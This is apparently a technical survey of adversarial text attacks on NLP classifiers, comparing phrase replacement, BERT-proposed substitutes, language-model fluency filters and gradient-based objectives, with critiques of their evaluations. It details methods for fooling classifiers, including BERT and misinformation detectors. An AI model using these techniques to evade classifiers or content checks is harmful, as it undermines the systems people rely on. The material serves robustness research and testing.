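| Film reviews, HowNet | 53.6% (59) | 73.6% (205) | 78.6% (214) |

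The adaptive search beat ranking by deletion every time, but its smallest lead was 1.3 points, on Yelp with HowNet, where the PWWS ranking beat both. On Yelp, the source of the candidates mattered more than the order: switching from WordNet to HowNet raised success by at least 30 points for all three methods.

The number of queries grows with the square of the text's length for the adaptive search, but only in proportion to the length for a fixed ranking. Yoo and colleagues therefore recommend a fixed ranking for long texts or when time is short. Otherwise they prefer particle swarm optimization or beam search, which keeps several promising sets of changes instead of one. On Yelp with WordNet candidates, a beam search that kept eight sets raised the success rate to 67.3% but took 9,674 queries per text.

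They also warn that papers often introduce a new search together with new candidates or constraints, so readers can't tell which change raised the success rate. The warning applies to the main comparison for BU-MHS. BU-MHS fooled the AG News CNN on 91.77% of the texts, compared with 82.75% for TextFooler. But TextFooler rejects texts whose USE similarity is too low, a constraint BU-MHS lacks. The two attacks also get their candidates from different sources.

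BU-MHS was slower than most of its rivals. Yang and colleagues report that it took 2.87 hours to attack the AG News CNN and 8.45 hours to attack an LSTM trained on the same data. PWWS took 1.05 and 2.62 hours, while PSO, the particle swarm attack, was slower than BU-MHS at 6.52 and 10.4 hours.

Later in 2021, Yang, Liu and colleagues, in *BESA*, replaced the search with simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a bad change in order to escape from a dead end. The method tries to minimize this score:

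score = confidence in the correct label + 0.01 × number of changed words

It always accepts a change that lowers the score. If a change raises the score, it accepts it with this probability:

probability of acceptance = exp( −increase in score / temperature )

The temperature starts at 1,000, and the search ends when the temperature reaches 50. One more change can raise the score by about 1 at most, so the search accepts each change with a probability of at least 98%. It therefore behaves more like random sampling among high-ranked words than gradual cooling.

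### What the phrases and the filter add

The full attack differs from PWWS in several ways, so its overall success rate is weak evidence of how much phrases help. Adding one part at a time is a better test. U-SPO uses single words from WordNet, HU-SPO adds HowNet, BU-SPO adds phrases and BU-SPOF adds the filter. The table gives the results for CNNs trained on AG News and on Yahoo! Answers, a set of user questions in ten topic classes.

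| Version | AG News: success | Words changed | USE similarity | Yahoo!: success | Words changed | USE similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-SPO | 85.76% | 4.82 | 0.8928 | 70.27% | 2.78 | 0.8176 |
| HU-SPO | 92.77% | 4.16 | 0.9028 | 90.14% | 1.85 | 0.7969 |
| BU-SPO | 91.77% | 4.32 | 0.9044 | 88.58% | 1.89 | 0.8017 |
| BU-SPOF | 93.44% | 4.17 | 0.9122 | 87.17% | 1.96 | 0.8292 |

HowNet accounts for most of the gain in attack success, about 7 points on AG News and 20 on Yahoo! Answers. On Yahoo! Answers, it also lowered similarity, even though the attack changed fewer words. The attack's loose rule for shared sememes may explain this drop.

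Adding phrases had little effect on these averages. Phrases did not raise the success rate in any of the nine combinations of dataset and victim model tested, and in seven they lowered it, by up to 2.35 points. They raised similarity by at most 0.0048 and left it unchanged to four decimal places in two cases. The number of changed words rose slightly in eight of the nine. Some of that rise may come from how words were counted, since Yang and colleagues do not say whether a replaced pair counts as one word or two.

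The filter raised similarity in all nine cases, by between 0.0019 and 0.0467. This is expected, because the filter selects texts by the same score that the evaluation reports. The increase shows that a round often contains several successes to choose from. It is not independent evidence that the chosen texts are better paraphrases, especially since sentence encoders give high scores to almost any two texts that share most of their words.

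The results also hint at how much they vary by chance. BU-SPO and BU-SPOF go through the same rounds until a round contains a success, so they should succeed equally often on the same texts and the same victim. But with the filter, the reported success rate was 1.67 points higher on the AG News CNN, 2.85 points higher on the LSTM, and 1.41 points lower on the Yahoo! CNN. Something other than the filter must have changed between the runs, perhaps the training of the victim or the sample of texts. One altered news item has the same wording in the original and extended evaluations, but the classifier's confidence in the correct label is 40.02% in one and 29.69% in the other.

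These unexplained differences are as large as the apparent drop in attack success from using phrases. Each test used 1,000 texts, and the AG News CNN classified about 907 of them correctly, so one percentage point is about nine texts. The reported drop from 92.77% to 91.77% may not be a real effect of using phrases.

A small average can also hide a larger effect on a few texts. If the attack replaced a pair in only one text out of 20, an average rise of 0.0016 would amount to 0.032 in each of those texts. The published tables don't give the share of changes that replaced a pair, which a tester would need to calculate this effect.

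### How good the replaced phrases are

The published examples are the main evidence for phrase replacement. They are the only evidence in the original paper, where Yang and colleagues illustrate what bigrams add by printing three altered texts. The table lists phrase changes from the original and extended work.

| Original phrase | Replacement | Does it fit? |
|---|---|---|
| baseball player | ballplayer | Yes |
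| information technology | IT | Yes, it is the usual abbreviation |
| Olympic Games | Olympiad | Yes, though it is more formal |
| Alfred Hitchcock | Alfred Joseph Hitchcock | Yes, it names the same person |
| a bit | a little | Yes |
| prostate cancer | prostatic adenocarcinoma | Only partly: it is a specialist's term for one type of the disease |
| rural areas | country | No, it needs "the" |
| New York | Empire State | No, in a news item that refers to the city |
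| information technology | computer science | No, it is a related field |

The good phrase replacements are clearly better than single-word changes to the same texts. In a news item about a judo fighter, PWWS turned "Afghan women make brief Olympic debut" into "Afghan women arrive brief Olympic introduction" and "first match" into "first peer". The phrase attack produced "first supply" when it was limited to single words. When it could also replace phrases, it changed only "Olympic Games", and the result reads like ordinary news.

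A valid change can fool the classifier even when an invalid one fails. "How do I become a ballplayer?" is a natural question with the same meaning as the original, and it lowered the classifier's confidence in the correct topic to 4.95%. The PWWS version, with "go" and "baseball actor", did not fool the classifier.

The failures resemble those of single-word swaps. In a film review, "rural areas" became "country", which left "the status of women in country". The two can be synonyms, but "country" needs an article here and "rural areas" doesn't. A lookup that ignores the surrounding words can't correct for this.

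"Empire State" is a nickname for the state of New York, so it is a synonym for one sense of "New York". Yang's (2022) doctoral thesis, *Adversarial Machine Learning on AI Model Attacks*, gives an example in which the attack replaced "NEW YORK" with "Empire State" in the dateline "NEW YORK (CNN/Money)". That dateline refers to the city, and no newspaper would print "Empire State" there. The news item reports on the pay of chief executives whose companies sent jobs overseas, and after the change an LSTM classified it as science and technology instead of business. The filter selected "Empire State", with a similarity of 0.9877, over another successful change that used "AFP", the name of a news agency, with a similarity of 0.9724.

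Even so, the example shows a real weakness in the classifier. Its answer depends on the dateline, which has no bearing on whether a story is business news, and a reader would still file this one under business. A more natural replacement would have shown the weakness more convincingly, and the classifier's confidence was only 66.68% before the change.

Yang and colleagues introduce their method with a short list of phrase replacements, some of which are poor. "Elementary school" is a good replacement for "primary school", but "data mining", the search for patterns in large datasets, is not a synonym for "machine learning", the study of programs that learn from data. The two fields overlap, as computer science and information technology do, but a statement that is true of one may be false of the other. Most of these poor replacements change a text's meaning but not the label a topic classifier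 should give it.

Replacing phrases doesn't prevent errors elsewhere in a text either, because the attack still replaces single words. In the Hitchcock review, it changed "did an excellent job" to "did an excellent duty".

### Coverage and the choice by damage

The attack can replace a two-word phrase as a unit only if the thesaurus lists it. Apart from "a bit", all the replaced pairs in the table are names or noun phrases. WordNet has few entries for looser combinations, such as "terrible acting" or "highly recommend", even though the words in them constrain each other. These combinations express much of the opinion in a review, so an attack on a sentiment classifier would usually have to replace their words individually. This may be why replacing phrases barely changed the results for film reviews, though similarity also has less room to rise in longer texts. The lookup only covers pairs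 of words, so the attack can't treat longer expressions as units either.

The attack adds to the problem by choosing, from the eligible words in WordNet and HowNet, the one that most lowers the classifier's confidence. In the diagram Yang and colleagues use to explain BU-MHS, the most damaging candidate for "value" in "The strategic value of information technology is flawed" was "love". The attack did not need it, because replacing "information technology" was enough to flip the label. In a text that needed more changes, the attack would have tested "love" next.

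One baseline in the evaluation chose a WordNet synonym at random and then used the same adaptive search as U-SPO, which differs mainly in choosing replacements by damage. On the AG News CNN, random choice succeeded on 82.42% of the texts with an average similarity of 0.8874, and choice by damage succeeded on 85.76% with 0.8928. Choosing by damage didn't lower the measured similarity, but it also changed fewer words (4.82 instead of 5.23), which probably raised the score. The encoder also barely distinguishes right senses from wrong ones, so the comparison doesn't show whether the individual replacements were worse.

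An attack could first remove candidates that do not fit the sentence and then choose the most damaging of the rest. BU-MHS checks fit only by part of speech. In BESA, the same group switched to candidates from BERT because, according to Yang and colleagues, sources such as WordNet and HowNet supply substitutes for each word without regard to its context. They did not compare BESA with BU-MHS, so it is unclear how phrases from a thesaurus would perform against single words from a language model.

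### Victim models, retraining and missing checks

Both evaluations attacked only small networks, CNNs and LSTMs. On film reviews, BU-MHS, PSO and TextFooler all succeeded every time against the CNN and a bidirectional LSTM, so the success rate cannot show which attack is better there.

BERT-type classifiers are harder to fool. In tests of BESA on film reviews, PWWS changed 1.83% of the words to fool a CNN and 5.21% to fool BERT, while TextFooler changed 2.83% and 10.12%. A phrase-based attack would probably also need more changes to fool BERT, and each change could make a sentence less fluent.

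The attack can also aim for a particular wrong label. It then chooses candidates by how much they raise the classifier's confidence in that label, and takes its substitute names from texts of that class. When Yang and colleagues tried to make AG News classifiers label other items as world news, BU-MHS succeeded on 94.67% of the texts with the word-based CNN and PWWS on 87.21%. Against a CNN that reads single characters, BU-MHS succeeded on 65.07% and PWWS on 32.61%. BU-MHS changed almost a quarter of the text there, with an average of 9.08 changes in items of about 38 words.

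In another experiment, they added adversarial examples to the training data of the AG News CNN, trained it again and repeated the attacks.

| Attack | Success before retraining | Success after retraining | Words changed before | Words changed after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PWWS | 81.98% | 73.42% | 6.03 | 8.17 |
| BU-MHS | 91.77% | 77.36% | 4.32 | 7.66 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that BU-MHS is harder to defend against than PWWS because its success rate is still higher after retraining. But retraining lowered the success rate of BU-MHS by 14.4 points, compared with 8.6 for PWWS, and cut its lead from 9.8 points to 3.9. BU-MHS also had to change about a fifth of the words in an average item, up from about a ninth. Some of its remaining successes may therefore be texts that a reader would reject, and the success rate does not separate these from valid examples.

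Neither of the 2021 versions reports human ratings, perplexity or a count of grammatical errors. The extended evaluation relies on USE similarity as evidence that the texts read naturally, but that score compares meanings and was not designed to measure fluency. An ungrammatical phrase such as "The status of women in country" can still score as very similar to the original.

There is little sign that later versions closed the gap. In Yang's thesis, the results tables for BU-SPO cover success, words changed and USE similarity, while the chapter on BESA also counts the grammatical errors that each attack added. In the abstract of the extended version, published in a journal in 2023, Yang and colleagues describe tests on four victim models and three datasets, as in 2021, and again claim the highest success and similarity with the fewest changes. They don't mention human ratings, perplexity or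 grammar counts there.

A small study could fill much of this gap. Readers would see pairs of texts, one from HU-SPO and one from BU-SPO, and judge meaning, label and grammar without knowing which method produced which text. The study would include only texts in which BU-SPO replaced a phrase, because the two versions should behave almost identically on other texts. The published averages include both kinds of text.

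### A web implementation from 2026

*TEXTUAL ADVERSARIAL EXAMPLE GENERATION SYSTEM* (Noor Azmi and Mohamed Hanum, 2026) describes a website that generates adversarial examples with an implementation of BU-SPOF. A user enters a text or picks a film review, and the site returns an altered version, its USE similarity to the original, and the change in the classifier's confidence. In a test on 15 chosen reviews, the system fooled an LSTM on 14. The successful texts averaged a similarity above 0.90.

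The implementation differs from the published method in that it ranks words by how much the confidence falls when it removes or masks them, as attacks with a fixed order do, instead of building up the best set round by round. Noor Azmi and Mohamed Hanum say their system can replace both single words and phrases, but all the changes in their four printed examples are single words, so the study adds no evidence about phrases. They present it as a proof of concept and note that it covers one victim model and does not compare the attack with others.

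Some of the printed changes are good, such as "inflow" for "influx". Others are errors that phrase replacement should prevent. "Underground films" became "clandestine films", and "go into the movies" became "pass into the movies". In a favourable review, "beautiful, sad, frightening and thought-provoking" became "beautiful, deplorable, fearsome and thought-provoking", which turns a remark about the film's mood into a criticism. All three texts scored above 0.99 for similarity.

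## Using a language model to filter, propose or score substitutions

A language model estimates how likely each word is in its context, so it can help detect errors that a thesaurus lookup can't, such as the missing article in "the status of women in country". An attack can use the model to filter candidates from another source, to propose candidates, or to score the text as part of the quantity that the search tries to minimize.

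### The filter in the genetic attack

Alzantot and colleagues built a filter into their genetic attack in 2018. Each time the attack alters a version of a text, it changes one word as follows:

1. It picks a word at random, favouring words with many close neighbours among the counter-fitted vectors and skipping common articles and prepositions.
2. It finds the word's eight nearest neighbours and drops any that lie beyond a fixed distance.
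3. It scores the remaining neighbours in the surrounding context with a language model from Google, and keeps the four that fit best.
4. It tries these in the text and picks the one that most raises the classifier's confidence in the wrong label.

Unlike BU-MHS, the phrase-replacing attack, the genetic attack removes the worst-fitting candidates before it chooses by damage.

The main victim was an LSTM with 90% accuracy on IMDB, a set of film reviews. Alzantot and colleagues cut the reviews from an average of 229 words to 100. The attack succeeded on 97% of 1,000 correctly classified reviews and changed 14.7% of the words on average. A simpler greedy attack, which applied the same four steps to a single version of the text, succeeded on 52% and changed 19%. Both attacks used the language model, so the difference is due to the genetic search, not the filter. Alzantot and colleagues did not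 test the attack without the filter, so their experiments don't measure how much it improved the text or how many successes it prevented.

Short texts were harder to attack. In a second task, the victim model predicted whether one sentence follows from another, and the attack could change only the second sentence, which averaged nine words. It succeeded on 70% of the pairs and changed 23% of the words.

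Twenty volunteers then labelled 100 altered reviews as positive or negative, and 92.3% of their answers matched the original label. They also rated how much 100 altered reviews differed from the originals, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very different). The average was 2.23, close to the scale's midpoint of 2.5, so the volunteers clearly noticed the changes, though Alzantot and colleagues call the difference small. Neither task tested grammar. The study is therefore good evidence that the sentiment survived but weak evidence that the text was fluent, which the language model was meant to protect.

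### Ranking candidates or setting a limit

A filter that keeps the four best candidates ranks them against each other and sets no minimum score. If a word has eight neighbours, the filter discards four even when all eight suit the sentence, and keeps four even when none do. The phrase "the one part I regarded slightly funny" could pass because "regarded" only had to be among the four best neighbours of "considered". TextAttack includes a filter of this type, which keeps a set number of top candidates.

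The alternative is a fixed limit on how much less likely the new word may be. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (Morris, 2020) scored WordNet synonyms with GPT-2 and rejected any whose log-probability was at least 2.0 lower than the original word's. These are natural logarithms, so a drop of 2.0 makes a word about 7.4 times less likely. A fixed limit can accept every candidate for one word and none for another.

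Because the limit is relative to the original word's probability, it is strict when that word was predictable and loose when it was surprising. If the original had a probability of 0.9, as "York" might after "New", a substitute needs a probability above 0.12. If the original had a probability of 1 in 50,000, a substitute needs only about 1 in 370,000. A tester can reject very unlikely substitutes by also setting an absolute minimum probability.

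GPT-2 also scores a word using only the words before it. "Regarded" may look reasonable after "the one part I", because the missing "as" becomes apparent only at "slightly funny". A filter could catch this error by also scoring the next few words, or by using a masked language model.

According to TextAttack's documentation, its GPT-2 filter assumes that the two texts it compares are identical before the swapped word. If the filter compares each new version with the original, that assumption fails once the attack has changed an earlier word.

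The filter can also compare each new version with the one before it, and TextAttack offers both options. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) describe three problems with using the current, already altered text, as the genetic attack does, in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*. Running the language model again in every round is slow. Each change can also allow or forbid other changes, so it is hard to determine which texts the attack could reach. The attack can also replace the same word several times, so its meaning drifts.

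Jia and colleagues also linked every word in a 50,000-word vocabulary to its neighbours in the counter-fitted vectors, then to the neighbours of those neighbours, and so on. One group of 19,122 words contained "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". Repeated swaps can therefore lead from praise to criticism, even though no single step joins two opposites. A log-probability limit would not stop this, and repeated swaps also loosen the limit, because two falls of just under 2.0 at the same position can make a word almost 55 times less likely.

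Jia and colleagues instead fix each word's allowed substitutes in advance, based on the original sentence, and let the attack change each word only once. But two swaps can each fit the original sentence and still clash with each other. For example, "make a decision" can become "take a decision" or "make a choice", but "take a choice" is odd. An attack that uses this rule should check every changed word again in the finished text.

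### Why a limit on the whole text misses a bad word

Some early attacks instead limited the score of the whole text. Minervini and Riedel (2018), in *Adversarially Regularising Neural NLI Models to Integrate Logical Background Knowledge*, searched for sentences on which a model's predictions are inconsistent, for example that sentence A contradicts B but B does not contradict A. They accepted only sentences with perplexity below a threshold. One result changed "A school is hosting an event" to the grammatical but absurd "A dog is hosting an event".

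Their sentences were short. In a longer text, perplexity hides local damage because it averages over all the tokens. If one word becomes less likely and nothing else changes, the effect is:

new perplexity ÷ old perplexity = exp( fall in log-probability ÷ number of tokens )

When a word becomes 100 times less likely, its log-probability falls by 4.6. The table shows how much this raises the perplexity of texts of different lengths, and how many such words an attack could add before perplexity rose by more than 10%.

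| Length in tokens | Rise in perplexity from one such word | Such words allowed by a 10% limit |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 26% | 0 |
| 40 | 12% | 0 |
| 100 | 4.7% | 2 |
| 230 | 2.0% | 4 |

In a 20-token sentence, the 10% limit rejects any single replacement that is more than 6.7 times less likely than the original word, so it is about as strict as Morris's filter. In a 230-token review, it accepts four replacements that are each 100 times less likely than the originals. A limit set on short sentences therefore filters out almost nothing when applied to full reviews.

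A bad word usually makes the next few words less likely too, so the rise is often larger than the table shows. But the attack can bring the average back down by replacing an unusual word elsewhere with a common one.

*Adversarial Examples for Natural Language Classification Problems* (2018) required the log-probability of the whole text to change by less than 2.0 in either direction. This limit does not loosen as the text gets longer, so a single word whose log-probability fell by 4.6 would break it in a text of any length. The limit applied in both directions because the aim was to keep each text about as correct as it had been, including reviews that were badly written to begin with.

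Errors still got through: "Isis claim responsibility for shooting" became "isis petition responsibility for shooting", and "never before has an fbi director" became "never until has an fbi director". A total, like an average, lets a more likely word in one place make up for a less likely one elsewhere. The language model was also weak, as it used only sequences of three words.

A limit on each changed word avoids both problems, because it doesn't depend on the length of the text and other words can't make up for an unlikely substitution. If the model splits a word into several tokens, the tester should add up their log-probabilities. Otherwise a rare word can look acceptable because its later tokens are easy to predict from the first.

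### Taking candidates from BERT

A filter can only choose among the words it receives. If all the neighbours of a word are bad, the attack has to accept a bad one or leave the word alone. Two attacks from 2020 avoid this by using BERT to propose words that suit the sentence.

*BAE* (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020) masks the word it will replace and takes BERT's 50 most probable words for the gap. It then removes candidates that have a different part of speech or lower the text's USE similarity to the original below 0.8. It chooses among the remaining words in the same way as TextFooler.

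*BERT-ATTACK* leaves the word being replaced visible to BERT, which tends to give candidates closer in meaning to the original. It is also faster, because one pass over the original text gives candidates for every position, while BAE needs a separate pass for each word it hides.

Rare words are harder to replace because BERT splits them into pieces and predicts each piece separately. With 50 predictions for each of three pieces, there are 125,000 possible combinations, most of which aren't words. BERT-Attack keeps the combinations with the lowest perplexity under BERT. Skipping rare words made the attack weaker, reducing a BERT classifier's accuracy on Yelp reviews to 7.1% instead of 5.1%.

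The change from word vectors to BERT is easy to see in the examples that Garg and Ramakrishnan print.

| Original | TextFooler (word vectors) | BAE (BERT) |
|---|---|---|
| This film offers many delights and surprises | This flick citations disparate revel and surprises | This movie offers enough delights and surprises |
| Our server was great and we had perfect service | Our server was tremendous and we assumed faultless services | Our server was decent and we had outstanding service |

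Both BAE sentences are grammatical, but "enough" is weaker praise than "many", and "decent" is weaker praise for a waiter than "great". BERT's substitutions replace grammatical errors with smaller errors of meaning, which are harder to notice.

Human ratings are consistent with the examples. Three people scored texts from 1 to 5 for grammar and for how likely the texts were to come from the original data. On one dataset, the average was 4.26 for the originals, 3.91 for BAE and 3.17 for TextFooler. The raters also identified the original sentiment more often in BAE's texts than in TextFooler's on all three datasets, but only by 1 to 6 percentage points, and their accuracy on both attacks was well below their accuracy on the originals. Using BERT improved fluency much more than it helped preserve meaning.

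(BAE can also insert new words. This makes it stronger, but the raters found the results less natural than those with replacements only.)

The raters for *BERT-ATTACK* gave altered film reviews 3.7 out of 5 for grammar, compared with 3.9 for the originals. They labelled 85% of the altered reviews correctly, compared with 91% of the originals. On sentence pairs, the share labelled correctly fell from 90% to 70%. The paper attributes this larger drop to words the two sentences share, since changing one can hide the connection between the sentences.

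BERT's candidates also produced a stronger attack in that evaluation. On film reviews, BERT-Attack cut a BERT classifier's accuracy from 90.9% to 11.4% by changing 4.4% of the words. TextFooler cut it to 13.6% by changing 6.1% of the words. The genetic attack cut it to 45.7% by changing 4.9%, but it was tested on only 50 reviews.

Garg and Ramakrishnan found a less consistent advantage. On single sentences from film reviews, BAE reduced an LSTM's accuracy to 24.2%, and TextFooler reduced it to 25.5%. Against a BERT classifier, TextFooler did better, reducing accuracy to 30.7% compared with 44.1% for BAE. Garg and Ramakrishnan suggest that BERT's predicted replacements disturb a BERT-based classifier less because it represents them much like the original words. BAE's similarity threshold may also have removed some of the strongest candidates.

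BERT assigns a probability to each prediction, so an attack can drop the least likely candidates. On film reviews, this made BERT-Attack only a little less effective. The classifier's accuracy under attack rose from 11.4% to 12.4%, and the attack needed slightly fewer queries.

### Why a fluent candidate can have the opposite meaning

Garg and Ramakrishnan illustrate the main weakness with the sentence "the food was good". If the attack hides "good", BERT may propose "bad". Diners often write both sentences, so a model trained to predict ordinary text should give both words a high probability. A fluency threshold can't accept one and reject the other, because both sentences are fluent.

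A language model that scores only the new text can judge its fluency but not whether it keeps the original meaning, because that requires comparing the two texts. Leaving the original word in the input gives BERT some information about the original text, but *BERT-ATTACK* acknowledges that BERT's candidates still include antonyms and unrelated words.

Filters can accept words that change a sentence's meaning, just as BERT can propose them. Morris ran a second attack that replaced words with their opposites, to test whether the usual constraints would reject them. In one film review, "please" became "displease", "love" became "hate" and "young" became "old". All three swaps passed the GPT-2 limit of 2.0, and the USE similarity of the complete sentence was still 0.92. Morris calls such a text a second-order adversarial example because it fools the model that checks the text, whether or not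 it also fools the victim.

Every attack that relies on a language model for fluency therefore needs a separate constraint on meaning. BAE uses sentence-encoder similarity, which is poor at detecting opposites. BERT-Attack removes antonyms with a dictionary, but only when the victim model classifies sentiment. Opposites can change the correct answer in other tasks too. For example, "Two men are sitting" supports "Two men are sitting down" but not "Two men are standing". The lack of an antonym filter in these tasks may have contributed to the drop in correct labels on sentence pairs.

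A dictionary of antonyms would not catch every change in meaning either. BERT-Attack changed "i highly recommend it" to "i inordinately recommend it" in a positive review, and the classifier switched to negative. "Inordinately" means excessively, which changes the reviewer's meaning, but it isn't an antonym of "highly".

To filter out antonyms, an attack could take candidates from BERT and keep only those whose counter-fitted vectors are close to the original word's, because these vectors separate antonyms almost perfectly. The attack would find fewer successful substitutions, and it would still need to check the sense and inflection of each word.

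### Putting fluency into the objective

A filter either accepts a word or rejects it. An attack can instead put a price on unlikely words and let the search decide whether a change is worth it. Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, built an attack called GBDA that minimizes this loss:

loss = margin loss + λ₁ × (−log-probability of the text) + λ₂ × (1 − BERTScore)

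The margin loss measures how far the classifier is from the wrong answer:

margin loss = max( score of the correct label − highest score of any other label + κ, 0 )

The adversarial loss reaches zero when a wrong label scores κ higher than the correct one, and Guo and colleagues set κ to 3, 5 or 10. BERTScore measures how similar the new text is in meaning to the original. It matches each token in the original to the most similar token in the new text, using vectors that depend on context, and averages these similarities with more weight on rare tokens. The fluency weight λ₁ is 1, and the meaning weight λ₂ is between 20 and 200.

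These weights determine how the attack trades fluency and meaning against the margin loss. Making a word 100 times less likely adds 4.6 to the loss, so the attack gains from the change if it lowers the margin loss by more than 4.6, other things being equal. With a meaning weight of 100, a drop of 0.046 in BERTScore adds the same amount. The 4.6 figure assumes that the fluency term is summed over the tokens, as in the published formula. If an implementation averages over them instead, the same word adds 0.23 in a 20-token sentence and 0.02 in a 230-token review, so the attack can damage long texts with almost no penalty.

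GBDA needs gradients, but it can't move from one word to another in small steps, so it gives every position a probability for every token in the vocabulary, with most of the weight on the original token at the start. It feeds the models a blend of token vectors weighted by these probabilities, with some random noise, and adjusts the probabilities a little in each of 100 rounds. It then samples up to 100 real texts from the probabilities and stops at the first that fools the classifier.

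GBDA cut the accuracy of a BERT classifier on AG News from 95.1% to 2.5%. To show the fluency term's effect, Guo and colleagues attacked a GPT-2 classifier with and without it and printed the results for two news items. The table lists some of the changes.

| Original | With the fluency term | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| The European Commission | The eurozone Union | Thecom Commission |
| accession talks with Turkey | accession talks with Barcelona | accessrage negotiations with Turkey |
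| Worldwide PC Market | Worldwide PC Index | No change |
| personal computers worldwide is expected to double | personal consumers worldwide is expected to double | personal computers worldwide pensions expected to doublearound |

Without the term, the attack joins pieces of words into strings that no one would write, while with it the output consists of real words in mostly grammatical sentences. But one of those sentences has Barcelona holding accession talks with the European Union, which a city can't do. In the item about computers, "Index" and "consumers" push the story towards business, the label the classifier then chose. A reader might hesitate too, so this is a doubtful example of a classifier error. The meaning term was active in both versions and did not prevent these changes.

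GBDA requires the gradients of the victim model and a language model that divides text into the same tokens as the victim. No suitable language model existed for BERT, so Guo and colleagues trained one. To attack a classifier without its gradients, they optimized texts against a GPT-2 classifier that they controlled, then tried up to 1,000 samples per text on a BERT classifier that returned only labels. The BERT classifier's accuracy on AG News fell to 8.8%, but the average USE similarity was 0.69, compared with 0.82 for the direct attack on BERT. GBDA can only replace tokens, so it can't add an article that a new noun needs.

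### A combined objective from 2026

Kalikman, Sukup and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting Text to Increase Translation Difficulty*, use a similar objective to make English texts harder for translation systems. Their method minimizes this score:

score = expected translation quality + 20 × grammar loss + 50 × cohesion loss

A model estimates translation quality from the English text alone. The grammar loss is low when a classifier trained to recognize acceptable sentences is confident that the text is acceptable. The cohesion loss keeps the versions in the search similar to one another, but not necessarily to the original. The texts only have to be hard to translate and well formed, so nothing in the score preserves the original meaning.

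In each round, the search uses gradients to find the most promising token swaps, keeps the best of about 50 versions and adds a few random ones. One variant, ATO-Direct, swaps only whole words and at the end picks the version with the lowest perplexity. The other, ATO-TwoPhase, can also swap pieces of words. This produces nonsense, so a second phase of 40 rounds changes the text again to minimize perplexity alone.

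Perplexity comes from 200 texts in the following table. The ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5, come from versions of 25 texts.

| Version | Perplexity | Grammar rating | Plausibility rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.3 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| ATO-Direct | 224.9 | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| ATO-TwoPhase | 68.5 | 2.4 | 2.8 |

The two-phase texts are as fluent as the originals when measured by perplexity, but readers rated them the least grammatical, below texts with three times the perplexity. A search that directly minimizes a language model's score finds texts that score well but may not read well.

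In one example from the two-phase method, "The Iraq Study Group presented its report at 12.00 GMT today" first became "bone sensitive shopping duo frontd its maya at keeping GMT today" and then "That odd old man insulted Marta at the market today". The final sentence is good English but is unrelated to the original. That is acceptable for a translation benchmark, but it would make the example invalid in an attack on a classifier.

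### Cost, access and typical failures

| Use of the language model | Computing cost | Access to the victim | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | A score for every candidate, often repeated as the text changes | Confidence scores | A bad word passes because the others are worse or the text is long |
| Source of candidates | One pass per text or per replaced word | Confidence scores | A fluent word with a different or opposite meaning |
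| Part of the objective | Repeated passes forwards and backwards through several models | Gradients of the victim or of a substitute | The search gives up meaning for fluency, or finds text that only the model rates as fluent |

*BERT-ATTACK* reports running times for attacks on film reviews with BERT as the victim. BERT-Attack took 16 seconds per review, TextFooler took 42, and the genetic attack took 2,582. The language model accounts for only part of the difference, since the genetic attack also sent the victim 14 times as many queries as BERT-Attack. Alzantot and colleagues measured 43.5 seconds per successful genetic attack, but with a smaller victim and shortened reviews.

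GBDA takes about 20 seconds per example, because gradients make up for the time each round takes. Attacks that use large models take much longer. The perplexity phase of ATO-TwoPhase, which runs on a model with 72 billion parameters, used about 191 hours of GPU time for 350 texts, or roughly half an hour each.

A tester who can see only confidence scores could sensibly start with BERT's candidates, a limit on each changed word and a separate check on meaning. An objective with a fluency term makes more sense for developers who test their own model and have its gradients.

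### Setting a threshold from unaltered text

A limit such as 2.0 has no special status. The right value depends on the language model and on the kind of text, and a tester can estimate it before running any attack:

1. Collect a few hundred unaltered texts of the same kind as the test texts, and score them with the language model the attack will use.
2. Record the log-probability of each word that the attack would be allowed to change. A value that 99% of these words exceed can serve as the absolute minimum for a candidate.
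3. Ask people to write acceptable substitutes for a sample of the words, and record how much each one lowers the log-probability of that position and the next few words. Set the limit on the fall so that it accepts about 95% of them.
4. Insert deliberate errors into the same texts, such as wrong senses and wrong inflections, and count how many pass both limits.

The absolute minimum should apply only to words that the attack has changed. It is set so that 1% of ordinary words fall below it, which means a normal 230-word review contains two or three such words.

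An absolute cap on whole-text perplexity is a poor substitute for these steps, because ordinary texts vary too much in perplexity. Kalikman and colleagues' original texts had an average perplexity of 69.3, with a 95% confidence interval of about ±43. An interval that wide for 200 texts suggests that a few scored far above the rest. A cap high enough to accept those would also accept damaged versions of the others, so a tester who uses perplexity should compare each altered text with its original.

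The language model should also suit the material. *Adversarial Examples for Natural Language Classification Problems* trained one on the texts of each task, so that it learned what a typical review or spam message looks like. But the paper dropped the limit for spam, because the messages were often too malformed for the model to be useful. The fourth step would reveal this problem early. If a limit that accepts most good substitutes also accepts most of the deliberate errors, the tester needs a different model or check.

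## Replacing longer phrases and rewriting whole passages

Some substitutes need more or fewer words than the original. For example, "country" needed a "the" where "rural areas" did not. An attack that can change the length of the text can also adjust the small words around a substitution. In *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* (Przybyła, McGill and Saggion, 2024), a language model rephrased "The recent rise of food prices is resulting in widespread discontent" by changing "rise of" to "surge in" and "is resulting in" to "has caused". A single-word attack could not have produced either change.

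Longer replacements also give an attack many more candidates, and more room to change what the text means.

### Merging and inserting words

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualized Perturbation for Textual Adversarial Attack*, built an attack called CLARE that can shorten or lengthen a text by one word at a time. It uses a masked language model related to BERT and tries three actions at each position:

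- replace: hide a word and fill the gap with another;
- insert: open a gap after a word and fill it;
- merge: hide two adjacent words behind one gap and fill it with a single word.

For "cybersecurity chief" in a news item, the merge action produced "chief", "consultant", "administrator", "scientist" and "secretary". Choosing "chief" deletes "cybersecurity", while "secretary" changes the person's job. Merging doesn't need a thesaurus entry for the phrase, but the two words being replaced are hidden from the model. CLARE merges only noun phrases, because Li and colleagues found that this helps keep the text grammatical.

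A candidate must have a high enough probability under the language model and keep the text's USE similarity to the original above a threshold. CLARE picks the candidate that most lowers the victim model's confidence in the correct label and keeps the best action at each position. It then applies these actions, starting with the one that lowers confidence most, until the predicted label changes.

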